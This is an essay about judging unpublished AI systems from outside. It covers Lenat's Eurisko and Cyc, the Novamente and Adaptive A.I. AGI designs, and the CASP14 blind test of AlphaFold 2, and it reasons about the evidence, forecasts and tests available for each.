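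Haase wrote in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. Haase credited Lenat with trying to explain what had gone wrong, which was rare in AI projects.

### Eurisko's fleets

Lenat designed Eurisko to look for new heuristics as well as new concepts. Its heuristics were written in a language designed so that small changes to them would more often make sense. Lenat (1983) reported results in eight areas, including Lisp programming, three-dimensional computer chips and the design of war-game fleets.

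In the game *Traveller*, each player designs a fleet of up to 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits, choosing about 50 settings for every ship. Most entrants in the 1981 tournament brought about 20 large ships. Lenat brought 96, including 75 that were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons, and most of his opponents gave up within minutes. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, the victory made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States and an honorary admiral. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but Lenat and Eurisko won again.

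A tournament has some of the strengths of a blind test. Lenat could not know what his opponents would bring, and he did not score the battles. The wins are good evidence that the fleets were strong, but much weaker evidence about Eurisko, because Lenat and the program had designed the fleets together. Eurisko ran at night, for about 1,300 hours in all, and each morning Lenat deleted heuristics he thought were bad and added others. He credited himself with 60% of the 1981 win and Eurisko with 40%. His opponent in the final had designed a rather similar fleet without Eurisko.

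Lenat published most of these facts himself, but people left them out when they retold the story. To find out what Eurisko added, someone would have had to test its fleets against the best fleets Lenat could design in the same time with an ordinary battle simulator.

### The recovered source code

Lenat was open about AM at first. In his thesis he names the four files that made up the program and the computer that held them, and jokes that anyone who wants to steal it should take all four. He guarded Eurisko's code much more closely, and in later decades told people who asked that he had kept no copy of either program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, suggested that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, while sceptics online supposed that Lenat was concealing how much he had helped it. Haase's 1990 MIT thesis, the only known attempt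 to rebuild Eurisko, had no successors.

In November 2023 a programmer searched the web for the file names in the thesis. The search, described in White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, turned up Lenat's own directory in SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. A password had protected the directory until Lenat's death a few months earlier. Another enthusiast later ran Eurisko, "with almost no changes", in a modern version of the Lisp system Lenat had used.

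This shows that Eurisko was a real program and that enough of its code survives to run, but not that it achieved what Lenat reported. White_Flame records a successful run, but not one that reproduced the tournament designs or the other results. The Eurisko and *Traveller* files were harder to sort out than AM's, and the code is dense and often lacks comments. Even a complete copy would not show how the program would have performed without Lenat's morning edits, unless someone ran it for many nights without intervening.

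AM's code is more likely to settle old arguments. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame dates the files to about a year after the thesis. Lenat had altered the program from day to day, so the files may not match the version that made the published discoveries. But anyone who can read the Lisp should be able to check whether the control program was as simple as he claimed, which Ritchie and Hanna could only infer from his prose.

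### Questioning Cyc

Eurisko also eventually stopped producing useful ideas. Lenat concluded that people avoid this because they can draw analogies from an enormous store of everyday knowledge, and that somebody would have to write that knowledge down. In WIRED's *CYC-O*, an interview from April 1994, he recalled noticing in about 1983 that almost every branch of AI had the same problem. Programs without common sense failed when a question fell outside their speciality. One of his favourite examples was a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles.

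Lenat (1995) gave examples of what a program would need to know. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police. If the verb is "advocated" instead of "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know something about police and demonstrations to tell who "they" are. Lenat thought that statistics about which words occur together could not settle this.

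Cyc's staff wrote facts and rules in a logical language, at about 80 minutes per rule. Lenat expected that people would have to enter everything by hand until Cyc understood enough English to read for itself. Around 1990 he estimated that Cyc had 0.1% of common sense and would need between 10% and 50% to reach that point.

Outsiders had trouble getting access to Cyc. Lenat's group then belonged to MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Goetz and Sandvik (1994) discussed the difficulty on an internet newsgroup. Goetz wrote that Cyc was free, but only to people who signed a nondisclosure agreement and had good enough computer security. He had asked for it about seven months earlier and had never received the forms. Whitten (1996) compiled *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* with help from other internet users.

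Demonstrations were easier to get. Lenat liked to show Cyc finding photographs by their meaning. For example, a request for an adventurous man brought up a rock climber. This took more than matching words, but someone had to describe the photographs to Cyc first. The audience also could not tell how many other requests would have failed.

Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, attended a demonstration of Cyc in 1994 with questions he had prepared, and wrote a report on it. Cyc had about half a million rules by then. Its developers said that, as of that March, its grammar module could properly handle about 75% of the sentences in the news stories of a typical issue of *USA Today*. The example Pratt recorded of Cyc translating English into its logical language was "A girl is on a white lounge chair". This sentence has only one sensible reading, so translating it doesn't require the kind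 of knowledge needed for Lenat's example about police and demonstrators.

Pratt called for more objective measures of progress. People were still arguing about his report in 2001, in a mailing-list exchange titled *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*. One participant thought that if Pratt cared so much about better measures, he should create them. Another answered that Pratt had been politely suggesting that Lenat stop making claims he could not back up, and called the report "a pretty big black eye" for the project. The second participant conceded that Cyc might be ahead of its rivals, but cared more about whether it could usefully apply common sense, which they said it clearly could not do in 1994.

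A visitor who brings their own questions stops the developer from choosing what to show. How much this reveals depends on which possibilities the visitor wants to tell apart. Suppose a visitor asks 40 questions that are a fair sample of common sense, and Cyc answers none of them (these numbers are invented, not Pratt's). If Cyc knew 10% of common sense, the least that Lenat thought it needed, the probability of this result would be 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. If it knew 0.1%, the probability would be 0.999⁴⁰, or 96%, which is 65 times as high. But the result would be only 1.4 times as likely if Cyc knew 0.1% as if it knew 1%. A few hours of questions are therefore enough to show that Cyc knows far less than Lenat thought it needed, but not whether its knowledge has grown tenfold in a few years.

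A visitor could learn even less from such a session about whether Cyc would eventually work. Lenat and his critics both expected a nearly empty Cyc to fail most questions. They disagreed about how it would perform once it was full, and a poor performance in 1994 is almost no evidence for either side. A visitor would also struggle to learn why Cyc had failed a question. Perhaps nobody had entered the fact, which the staff could fix in an hour or two. Or Cyc might have had the fact but failed to find it in time, a problem likely to get worse as it grew. To tell which had happened, a visitor would need longer access and staff who would answer follow-up questions. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had something closer to this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.

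### The predictions and the outcome

Outsiders needed no access at all to check Lenat's schedule.

| Made in | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Staff would encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993 | They switched to encoding what encyclopedias leave unsaid |
| About 1990 | The pump would be primed by 1995 | In 1995 Cyc had about 1 million assertions, which people had entered by hand |
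| 1995 | Cyc would start learning by reading and discovery within ten years | In 2006 a system that used Cyc to turn text into logic got about half its sentences right |
| 2001 | Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007, and all of humanity's knowledge by 2011 | It had about 15 million assertions in 2015 |

In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc and said that most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge in fields such as finance. According to a long archival history that Tsai summarizes in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years, but the breakthrough that Lenat had repeatedly predicted never came.

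Some of the delay had ordinary causes. For example, the staff adopted a more expressive logical language around 1990 and had to enter about a million assertions again. But the forecast date for the reading stage kept moving back. It was five years away in 1990 and up to ten years away in 1995, and in 2001 Lenat again expected Cyc to finish reading everything within about ten years. An expert who knew nothing about Cyc's design could have lowered their estimate of its chances a little each time the date moved.

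Lenat's prediction about a threshold is more damaging than any of the dates he missed. In 1991 he expected that at about 10 million facts, Cyc would learn more easily by reading than from its staff. Cyc had passed that number by 2015, when he judged the work of preparing it to learn for itself 95% done. Yet his last paper, written with Gary Marcus in 2023, describes people still checking every rule by hand before it was added. A late project can still succeed, but one that reaches its threshold without the promised effect has a problem with its method, or at least with its founder's understanding of it. A defender could reply that 10 million was only a guess. Lenat later estimated that a typical person knows 100 million assertions, and Cyc has never come close to that number.

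Lenat was also wrong about statistical learning. For decades he dismissed neural networks as a search for a "free lunch", because he thought a program could learn only at the edge of what it already knew. In the 2023 paper, he and Marcus accepted that ChatGPT, which learned English from text, often understood it better than Cyc did. They hoped that such models might translate English into Cyc's logic.

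### The case for Cyc

Cyc found paying customers. MIT Technology Review described its use at the Cleveland Clinic, where it helped find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could ask for patients with bacteria after a particular heart operation, and the system was designed to return suitable patients with a chain of reasoning for each. Lenat said in 2019 that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions had been there before the project began. If that is right, the answers relied heavily on Cyc's general knowledge. *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), a paper from Cycorp, the company Lenat set up in 1995 to continue the project, argued that machine learning finds correlations rather than causes, needs large amounts of data and cannot explain its results, and that Cyc avoids all of these problems. By Lenat's account, the company also stayed profitable and out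 of debt.

Cyc's customers are evidence that it was useful, but Lenat had claimed much more for it. In the clinic's system, doctors typed a query and then picked what they meant from Cyc's suggestions, so they did much of the language understanding themselves. Former employees have written anonymously online that they often could not tell how much of a commercial project depended on common-sense reasoning and how much on algorithms written for that customer. One recalled programmers working late to hand-code features for a demonstration the next day without telling Lenat, who believed that Cyc derived such answers from general principles. Anonymous recollections deserve limited weight, but if this one is accurate, an outsider could have questioned Lenat for days, received honest answers, and still misjudged the system.

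Supporters also complained, fairly, that critics had seen too little of Cyc to condemn it. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, quotes a researcher whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades, and who thought it was still the most advanced knowledge base in the range of human thoughts it could express. Ernest Davis and Marcus, who sympathised with Lenat's general approach, wrote in 2015 that outsiders could hardly tell what the project had achieved. Nobody had published a systematic evaluation, and the organisations that had tested Cyc privately did not share their results. Even Wolfram, who had known Lenat for about forty years, never managed to use it.

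Cycorp caused much of this ignorance. It released part of Cyc as OpenCyc in 2001 but withdrew it in 2017, and it took most of its public documentation off the web between 2014 and 2016. OpenCyc attracted few users, but this is weak evidence about the full system, because OpenCyc left out most of Cyc's knowledge.

Cycorp could easily have answered its critics, without revealing any of Cyc's rules, by publishing the system's score on the Winograd schema challenge. This became a standard test for AI, built from sentences like the one about the police and the demonstrators, and Lenat often cited it as a mark of real understanding. In 2016 Davis made an easier offer, inviting the company to pick any task on which Cyc would clearly do well. Cyc never appeared on a public benchmark, and outside experts should have held the lack of scores against it more than the lack of published code.

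## Novamente and the private AGI designs of the 2000s

In the 2000s, several small companies tried to build artificial general intelligence, but they gave outsiders much less to try than Cyc, whose visitors could bring questions for it to answer. Two of them, Ben Goertzel's Novamente and Peter Voss's Adaptive A.I., published outlines of their designs but withheld some details. Goertzel, a mathematician, also spent years on mailing lists answering people who asked how he could know that an unfinished system would work. He later published the design at book length, so readers can compare what outsiders thought of it before and after it was published.

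### What the two companies disclosed

Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, described a prototype that stored everything it learned in a single network. The system stored lists of numbers from its real or simulated sensors as patterns. It merged new patterns with old ones that were nearly the same, deleted those that proved unimportant, and linked patterns that occurred close together in time or space. Recognising one pattern made the linked ones easier to recognise, which helped with ambiguous input. Voss left out "certain algorithmic details" because the company owned them. For instance, he described the method for acquiring patterns only as a proprietary version of lazy learning, in which a program stores examples and generalises from them only when it needs to.

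These omissions mattered less than one might expect, partly because Voss described the main innovation as the choice and combination of established techniques. The project's prospects depended most on his published assumption that a system able to learn like a higher animal would need no further basic functions to acquire language, logic and abstract thought. If that assumption was wrong, the project would have failed whatever its unpublished pattern-matching methods were. Voss admitted that the assumption was controversial, and supported it with evidence from psychology, genetics and the short time that evolution took to get from apes to humans. An outside expert could examine that argument without seeing any code.

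Voss also listed tests that the prototype should pass in simple simulated worlds. In one, it had to learn the normal appearance of a guarded building and then tell familiar disturbances from unfamiliar ones. In another, it had to identify at least a hundred objects and learn new names from a trainer. The company could have run these tests for outsiders without revealing its algorithms, although passing them would have supported only the half of the argument about animals.

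Novamente was a larger design at an earlier stage. Goertzel (2007) said in a talk that the program was perhaps 40% complete. It had been a spare-time project from 2001 until 2007, when the company put three people on it full time. Novamente controlled a humanoid figure in a simulated world. A human teacher, who controlled another figure, tried to teach Novamente simple things, such as playing fetch or remembering that a hidden object still exists. Parts of the software had earned money in consulting work for the US National Institutes of Health and an Army intelligence command, but these customers did not want to pay for general intelligence.

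Goertzel (2007) described a process called map encapsulation as part of how Novamente would think. If the system kept using its entries for "cat", "mouse", "tail" and "furry" together, it would create a new entry for the whole group, which it could then reason about. Goertzel thought that by recognising such patterns in its own behaviour, a system could develop a model of itself and eventually reflective awareness. A competent programmer could implement the grouping from this description, but the claim about awareness is a hope about what would happen if the feedback worked.

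### Joshua Fox's question

In April 2007 Joshua Fox, a member of a mailing list about the future of AI, noted that Goertzel had confidently said Novamente would work, and asked what evidence AGI builders had for such beliefs. Fox could think of two good grounds for believing in an invention before it works. One is a clear, simple mathematical theory verified by experiments, even if they are pure science unrelated to the invention. The other is successful tests of components or crude prototypes. He asked whether anyone building AGI had either.

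Goertzel replied that there was no solid proof. The team had mathematical conjectures that looked highly plausible and that, if true, would imply that Novamente would work, provided that the programmers implemented it properly and got many details right. Proving the conjectures would be a big, hard job, so the team had chosen to build the system and find out. Goertzel pointed out that the Wright brothers did not prove that their aeroplane would fly before they built it, but trusted an intuitive model of aerodynamics that turned out to be correct. He considered Novamente's case a little more rigorous because the team had at least stated its conjectures.

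This was a candid answer, and it told outsiders what would have to be true for the design to succeed. But a set of plausible conjectures can be a weak basis for confidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the design needed ten conjectures to be true and each had a 90% chance. If they were independent, the chance that all ten were true would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An 80% chance of implementing everything properly would lower that to 28%. If the truth of one conjecture made the others more likely, the 35% could be as high as 90%, so an outsider would want to know how they were related. An outsider would also discount any estimate of a conjecture's probability that came from the person who proposed it.

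Other members of the list argued about what success would mean. One said that the lack of a precise definition of AGI on Novamente's website had immediately raised doubts about the project. Goertzel considered this a red herring, because people can argue forever about the difference between a cup and a bowl. He proposed a practical goal instead, such as getting good grades at online universities. Another member suggested listing 1,000 tasks and testing an AGI on 100 of them. This would have been a respectable blind test if the builder did not know which 100, but a system that was 40% complete had little chance of passing it even if its design was sound.

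### What the Wright brothers had measured

The comparison with the Wrights supports Fox more than Goertzel. In 1901 the brothers flew a glider whose wings they had designed from published tables of air pressure, and it produced only about a third of the lift they expected. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and tested some 200 model wings. In 1902 they made between 700 and 1,000 flights in a glider designed from the new measurements, and during those flights they solved the remaining control problem with a movable rudder. Before the first powered flight in December 1903, they ran the engine and propellers on the ground and measured the thrust.

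So the Wrights had both of Fox's grounds for belief: a theory they had corrected by experiment and a working prototype that lacked only an engine. The intuition Goertzel credited them with had already failed once, which they discovered by measuring the lift.

*Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection of 2006 workshop papers edited by Goertzel and Pei Wang, reported an experiment in which Novamente learned to play fetch from repeated partial rewards. The experimenters used only one of the system's main components, a method of reasoning with uncertain information called Probabilistic Logic Networks, together with some simple pattern-finding. They left out evolutionary learning and the mechanism for allocating attention because they wanted to see what the logic could do alone.

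That is a fair test of a component, so it is some evidence of Fox's second kind. But it is weak evidence about Novamente as a whole, because the central idea of the design was that its components would achieve together what none could achieve alone. A paper in the same volume uses an Easter egg hunt to illustrate how the components were meant to cooperate, but it describes the intended behavior of the finished system.

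Engineers can test a wing and an engine separately and calculate fairly well how they will perform together, but Richard Loosemore, another AGI designer, argued in the workshop volume that builders of intelligent systems cannot do this. A complex system's behaviour may be almost impossible to derive from the rules its parts follow, so he thought researchers should experiment systematically to find out which mechanisms produce which overall behaviour. He later wrote on a mailing list that no AGI project could remove the uncertainty beforehand because no prototype was feasible, and said that Goertzel agreed about prototypes. He argued that investors who wanted AGI would have to accept a last step of research. A critic answered that this argument was little more than intuition, and that it was up to the builders to prove their project was viable.

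Loosemore may have been right that a builder should not be expected to produce a prototype. But if this is because nobody can tell from the parts how the whole will behave, then the builder cannot tell either, and has lost most of the reason for confidence.

### The researcher and the tribesman

Goertzel gave a better defence in October 2008, after someone on another list kept complaining that he had given no argument for his designs. When Goertzel pointed to his published work, the critic said a sensible idea should fit into a few paragraphs of an email. Goertzel answered with a story, which he admitted was condescending, and posted it on his blog as *Parable of the Researcher and the Tribesman* (2008).

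In the story, a medical researcher tells a tribesman that a cure for his son's disease is probably no more than a decade or so away. The researcher has found a compound that blocks the protein responsible. It makes rats ill, but chemists have removed similar side effects from similar compounds before. The tribesman asks whether the drug has cured anyone, and it has not. He objects that his son is not a rat, and that earlier visitors in white coats sold his wife diet pills that did nothing. The researcher suggests reading the papers, but the tribesman, who is already treating the boy with leeches, cannot follow them.

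Goertzel argued that people can have good reasons for confidence that they cannot convey to someone who lacks the background. A drug researcher, for example, can understand something about how a drug works before any patient has taken it. Goertzel thought that a theoretical framework likewise let some AGI designers understand something about their systems before finishing them, and that three-quarters of any popular account of his work would have to be background. Even a good design may therefore be impossible to justify in the few paragraphs a critic insists on.

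The argument is sound within its limits, but the researcher in the story has evidence that Novamente lacked. The compound blocks a protein already known to cause the disease, and there is a record of what happens when chemists modify drugs of this type. These are close to Fox's two grounds. Even so, the researcher is probably too confident, since about nine in ten drugs that reach human trials never win approval. The tribesman's complaint about diet pills is also more reasonable than it sounds, because it is a crude base rate and someone who cannot read the papers has little other evidence.

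Some of Novamente's critics could read the papers. A supporter had told the economist Robin Hanson that even a very bright person could not be expected to see the promise of this kind of design without thinking about it for a long time. Someone who had read the detailed design replied on the mailing list that they firmly believed people could build an AGI on top of Novamente and admired what the team had done with its resources, but thought a simpler approach would probably get there first. This reader said the design had large holes where, in effect, "a miracle happens here", such as the lack of a worked-out way to reason by analogy. The reader also suggested that Novamente looked so promising partly because so much of it was still undecided that it could be made to fit almost anything.

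That last remark applies to unpublished systems in general. The designers of an unfinished system have not yet had to make the compromises needed to get it working, and a supporter can imagine each gap filled in the best possible way. By reading the design, this outsider could identify gaps that nobody could have found from a summary. Long questioning might also have revealed them, by giving an outsider interactional expertise in the design, and would have shown whether the designers knew about them.

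The fictional researcher says that almost everyone who has read the papers carefully gives the drug a serious chance. Outsiders should treat such claims with caution, because few people will work through a long technical design unless they already find it promising. Sceptics mostly stop early, so they are not counted among the careful readers.

### Whether anyone can know before testing

Fox's second ground for belief was a successful test, and some people on these lists thought only a test could count. In a November 2008 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that some people believe, almost as a religious principle, that nobody can know a design will work until someone tests it. He thought the principle was a useful guard against stupidity, overlooked flaws and self-deception, but that people can clearly get a very good idea beforehand of which designs will work.

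Someone in the discussion of that essay put this in terms of information. If an engineer tests four plausible designs and keeps the best, the tests contribute at most log₂ 4, or 2 bits, to the choice. If the engineer began with a million possible designs, narrowing them down to those four took log₂ 250,000, or about 18 bits, and the engineer did that by thought alone. A reader objected that the engineer's thinking relies on many earlier tests by other people, of things like the strength of materials and air resistance. Both points are right. Engineers can predict that a bridge will stand because others have thoroughly tested the theory behind it, but AGI designers in 2008 had no comparable theory of intelligence.

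Yudkowsky was stricter than Fox about what designers should believe. In *Failure By Affective Analogy*, he argued that designers should not expect good results from an AI system unless they have a good, specific idea of how it will produce them. In his view, designers might be right if they know that a design will work, but should expect it to fail if they merely hope so. By this standard, Goertzel's unproved conjectures were not enough.

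In *Dreams of AI Design*, he also advised readers not to give venture capital to anyone who says that an AI will do something just as humans do. He wanted them to ask the designer to explain what the system does, and why it will do it, without pointing to humans as an example. He took his example of a good answer from chess. People could talk endlessly about wanting a program to make good moves, but they made no progress until somebody thought of searching through the possible moves and replies.

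This question is useful to an outside expert because a designer can answer it in part without revealing the whole design. Voss's paper does only moderately well. He describes real mechanisms for storing and linking patterns, but for language and logic he appeals to how little separates humans from other animals. Goertzel rejected copying the brain on the grounds that nobody understood it well enough. But he based his plan for Novamente's development on Jean Piaget's stages of childhood, and a program that has learned to play fetch may have no tendency to go through the later stages. Map encapsulation passes the test as a way of grouping concepts but not as an explanation of awareness.

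Later events counted against the stricter rule, that designs fail unless their builders know they will work. Yudkowsky's examples of bad reasoning included people who praised neural networks for being decentralised, like democracies. Neural networks went on to produce the most capable AI systems of the following years, and their developers could not have explained beforehand how a network trained to predict text would come to write working programs. His defenders reply that he was criticising an argument and never said that neural networks would fail. That is a reasonable reading of what he wrote about analogies, but it does not defend the stricter rule. An expert who relied on that rule would have dismissed a successful method because its supporters argued for it badly.

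### Four designers answer the same questions

Outsiders can get past short summaries and flattering analogies by asking several designers the same questions. At the 2006 workshop, the computer scientist Stan Franklin suggested that LIDA, his model of how the mind works, could also serve as a framework for comparing AGI designs. Goertzel then wrote a list of simple questions, based mostly on Franklin's framework, that were meant to suit any AGI design. Goertzel, Franklin and two other designers, Pei Wang and Alexei Samsonovich, answered them. Goertzel, Franklin and colleagues published the answers unedited in the 2007 volume.

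A shared list of questions gives designers less freedom to choose their topics. In an ordinary paper, a designer with a good theory of memory and no theory of planning can write only about memory. The gap is visible on a questionnaire, particularly when three other people have answered the same question. Outsiders can also see where designs that sound different use the same mechanism, or where designers use the same word for different things. A secretive company can answer the questions without revealing much, because the answers need not include any algorithms.

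The designers answered the questions themselves, and nobody checked their answers against running programs. One participant chose the questions, mainly from another participant's theory, so they probably suited those two designs better than a design that divides up the mind differently. Only those who accepted Goertzel's offer took part. A questionnaire like this can help an outsider find out how complete and clear a design is, but it is a poor way to find out whether the design will work. To judge that, an outsider would also want to ask what result, within a year or two, would make the designer change course.

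### After the design became public

In January 2008, Goertzel and his collaborators released OpenCog, an open-source framework that drew on Novamente's code. They published the cognitive design they intended to run on it, which became known as CogPrime, in 2014 in the two volumes of *Engineering General Intelligence*. Anyone could then study both the code and the design, but this made it hardly any easier to agree on the design's prospects.

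Few people had both the knowledge and the patience to assess the OpenCog design. *[LINK] Engineering General Intelligence (the OpenCog/CogPrime book)*, a discussion of an advance copy on the rationalist forum LessWrong, described the second volume as a 700-page overview. One commenter doubted that the forum's members could look through the design and tell whether a known technical problem ruled it out, or whether it resembled a successful system and deserved closer study. Another called OpenCog a heavyweight in the small field of people trying to build AGI, but thought that most machine-learning researchers had little regard for its method of combining many different techniques. The people best able to find a flaw were therefore among the least likely to read the 700 pages.

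*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reviewed the published design, CogPrime, and concluded that it was "the most promising route to reach AGI". The review's argument relied on AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the best expected result. No computer can run AIXI. According to the review, CogPrime gains AIXI's power by doing roughly the same job with a form of inference that computers can carry out.

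The argument fails because Hutter's proofs about AIXI depend on its considering every computable explanation. They don't apply to a program that considers only the explanations its own rules can find in reasonable time. One could describe many designs, including bad ones, as practical approximations to AIXI. The reviewer had the whole published design available but still judged it by its resemblance to something impressive. Yudkowsky had warned about this mistake, though the comparison here was to a theorem rather than to the brain.

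The most informative assessments came from inside the project. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) set out a theory of how the design's processes should help one another, an idea the fetch experiment had not tested. It reported that OpenCog did not yet systematically control those processes as the theory required. The developers had implemented each process differently, partly for historical reasons, and planned to make them consistent in 2017 and 2018. An outsider who learned this would have known that OpenCog's results up to then, good or bad, did not properly test the theory.

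By 2023 the developers were moving to a rebuilt framework. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) presented CogPrime as the project's default design, but called it "somewhat flexibly defined" and acknowledged that it might change heavily as work went on. About sixteen years earlier, the reader of the private design had said much the same. On this point, early access was more useful than waiting for publication. The reader's judgement has held up because it was specific and did not predict dates.

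### The five-year forecast

In the 2007 talk, Goertzel said that Novamente could reach AGI in five years if it got enough funding and everything went right. He also suggested that, with a concerted effort to fund the field, somebody could quite possibly build powerful AGI by 2020 using computer science, without waiting for brain research. He remarked that "twenty, twenty" had a nice ring to it. He was more guarded in his preface to the workshop volume, from about the same time, where he wrote that it was difficult to predict objectively how near the goal was.

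Five years passed without success. When *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) opened a debate about AGI that January, Goertzel was still chairman of Novamente and AGI had not been built. This counts only a little against the design, because Goertzel's forecast depended on money that the company did not have when he made it. Suppose an outsider in 2007 gave Novamente a 20% chance of getting enough funding, and a separate 5% chance that the design would succeed within five years if funded (again, these numbers are invented). Learning only that Novamente had not succeeded by 2012 should have lowered the 5% to about 4%. If the outsider also learned that the money had never arrived, the estimate should have stayed at 5%.

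A forecast with such conditions is almost impossible to get wrong, so it is nearly useless as a track record. A builder's claim to lack only money is also weak evidence about the design, because builders would make it whether their designs were good or bad. Yudkowsky described the incentive in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, which looks back at his own early AI proposals. People in the AGI field of the time gave some credit to anyone who claimed to be ready to write code once funded, and very little to anyone who admitted to not yet knowing how to build an AGI. *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, a 2005 mailing-list message, observed that hardly anyone admitted to having tried and failed. People said instead that they had run out of time, money or staff, or that a few more years would be enough.

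Lack of money was nevertheless a handicap. Three people are very few for a system of that size, and the gap between small and large projects grew. Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) found in a survey that most AGI projects were still small or medium-sized, while the largest included DeepMind, backed by Google's parent company. But Goertzel had earlier been chief technology officer of Webmind, a company that also meant to build a thinking machine. It had more than 120 employees and closed without building one. His CV, Goertzel (2021), lists numerous AI research grants in the United States, Hong Kong and mainland China. So his work was not always short of money, although Webmind's design was different and research grants usually pay for narrower projects.

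Money could have paid programmers to finish the parts of Novamente that Goertzel had already worked out, and to make its control system follow the theory. Nobody had yet thought of a suitable method for reasoning by analogy, and money could only have paid people to look for one they might not find. The design also depended on the finished components working together as Goertzel expected, and ten years after the forecast nobody had properly tested whether they would.

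Goertzel had offered a much better test in the same talk. He thought Novamente was about a year from a "fully functional, artificial infant" in the simulated world, given a bit more funding, and he estimated the remaining work at seven to ten person-years. Three full-time staff could have done it in two to three and a half years with no new money. An infant that learned as he predicted, with all its components working together, would have been comparable to the Wrights' 1902 glider. An investor who doubted the whole plan could have paid for ten person-years of work, watched what the infant learned, and then decided whether to fund the rest.

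## AlphaFold 2: a blind test and a reconstruction

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or *residues*, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The sequence of residues fixes the shape, so in principle a computer could work out the shape from the sequence. Researchers tried to do this for half a century. Finding a shape in the laboratory can take years, and by 2021 experimenters had found the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, compared with billions of known sequences. In November 2020 DeepMind showed that its unpublished program AlphaFold 2 could predict most shapes about as accurately as an experiment. Most specialists believed this at once, more than seven months before they could read how the program worked. Unlike Novamente, DeepMind had a test that other people designed, ran and scored.

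### How the contest works

In the early 1990s several research groups seemed to be making rapid progress on predicting protein shapes, but their methods did not work in practice. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", in which researchers predicted shapes they already knew. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists set up CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest designed to prevent this.

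Every two years the CASP organisers collect sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not released, or are about to find. Entrants usually have three weeks to submit predictions. Independent assessors, who know each entrant only by a number, then compare the predictions with the experimental shapes. In the 2020 round, CASP14, 97 groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*.

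The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. It depends on how many residues are close to their correct positions once the predicted shape has been laid over the experimental one:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) A prediction with 60% of its residues within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8 would score 85.

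In Lupas and colleagues' rough guide, a largely random prediction scores about 20, one with the right overall fold scores about 50, and one that is accurate both overall and locally scores about 70. Above 80, more and more of the details are right. Above 90, the remaining differences are about the size expected from experimental errors and artefacts, according to CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020).

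### Group 427

The assessors first knew AlphaFold 2 only as group 427, so DeepMind's reputation could not influence them. At an online meeting in August 2020, one of them, Nick Grishin, said that the group either was close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow".

A system far from solving the problem could hardly have produced group 427's scores by luck. In 2018 the best predictions for the hardest proteins had scored only a little over 60, and that was a big advance on earlier rounds. The test's likelihood ratio was therefore very high, unless somebody had leaked the answers.

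Lupas's group, which belonged to the assessment team, could check this with a protein whose structure nobody knew, so the answer could not have leaked. The protein came from the membrane of a microbe, and the group had been trying to find its shape for almost a decade. It had X-ray measurements, but these leave out part of the information needed to calculate a shape. A sufficiently accurate prediction can supply the missing part. The group entered the protein in the contest, and AlphaFold 2's predictions let it solve the structure easily. The next-best predictions had the right overall fold but too many local errors to be much use.

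This second test gave much stronger evidence against cheating than one extra protein's score would have. Suppose, with invented numbers, an assessor had put the chance of cheating at 10%, and thought a genuine system had an 80% chance of solving the X-ray problem and a cheat only a 1% chance. Success would have reduced the assessor's suspicion from 10% to about 0.14%. Another fifty high scores on ordinary targets might have done little to reduce it, since someone with leaked answers could have produced those too.

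AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, and about two-thirds of the targets scored above 90. Another group did better on only four targets. On the hardest proteins, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, while the next-best prediction was below 60. DeepMind later reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method (both figures leave out the worst-placed 5% of residues).

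The scores measured DeepMind's staff and program together. *AlphaFold 2* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the slides for the team's conference talk on 1 December, lists several manual interventions. For example, the team folded one very long protein in four parts and then joined them, and added five related sequences by hand for a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Eurisko presented the same difficulty on a much larger scale, because Lenat had helped to design its fleets. The interventions that the slides describe in detail concern only a few proteins, so they cannot explain a lead across nearly all of the targets.

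### What specialists accepted and what they doubted

The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi had worked on protein structure prediction for over a decade. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020), a long blog post from that December, he agreed with the organisers that DeepMind had solved the problem for single protein chains. His view had changed a lot since the 2018 contest, after which he did not expect scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s.

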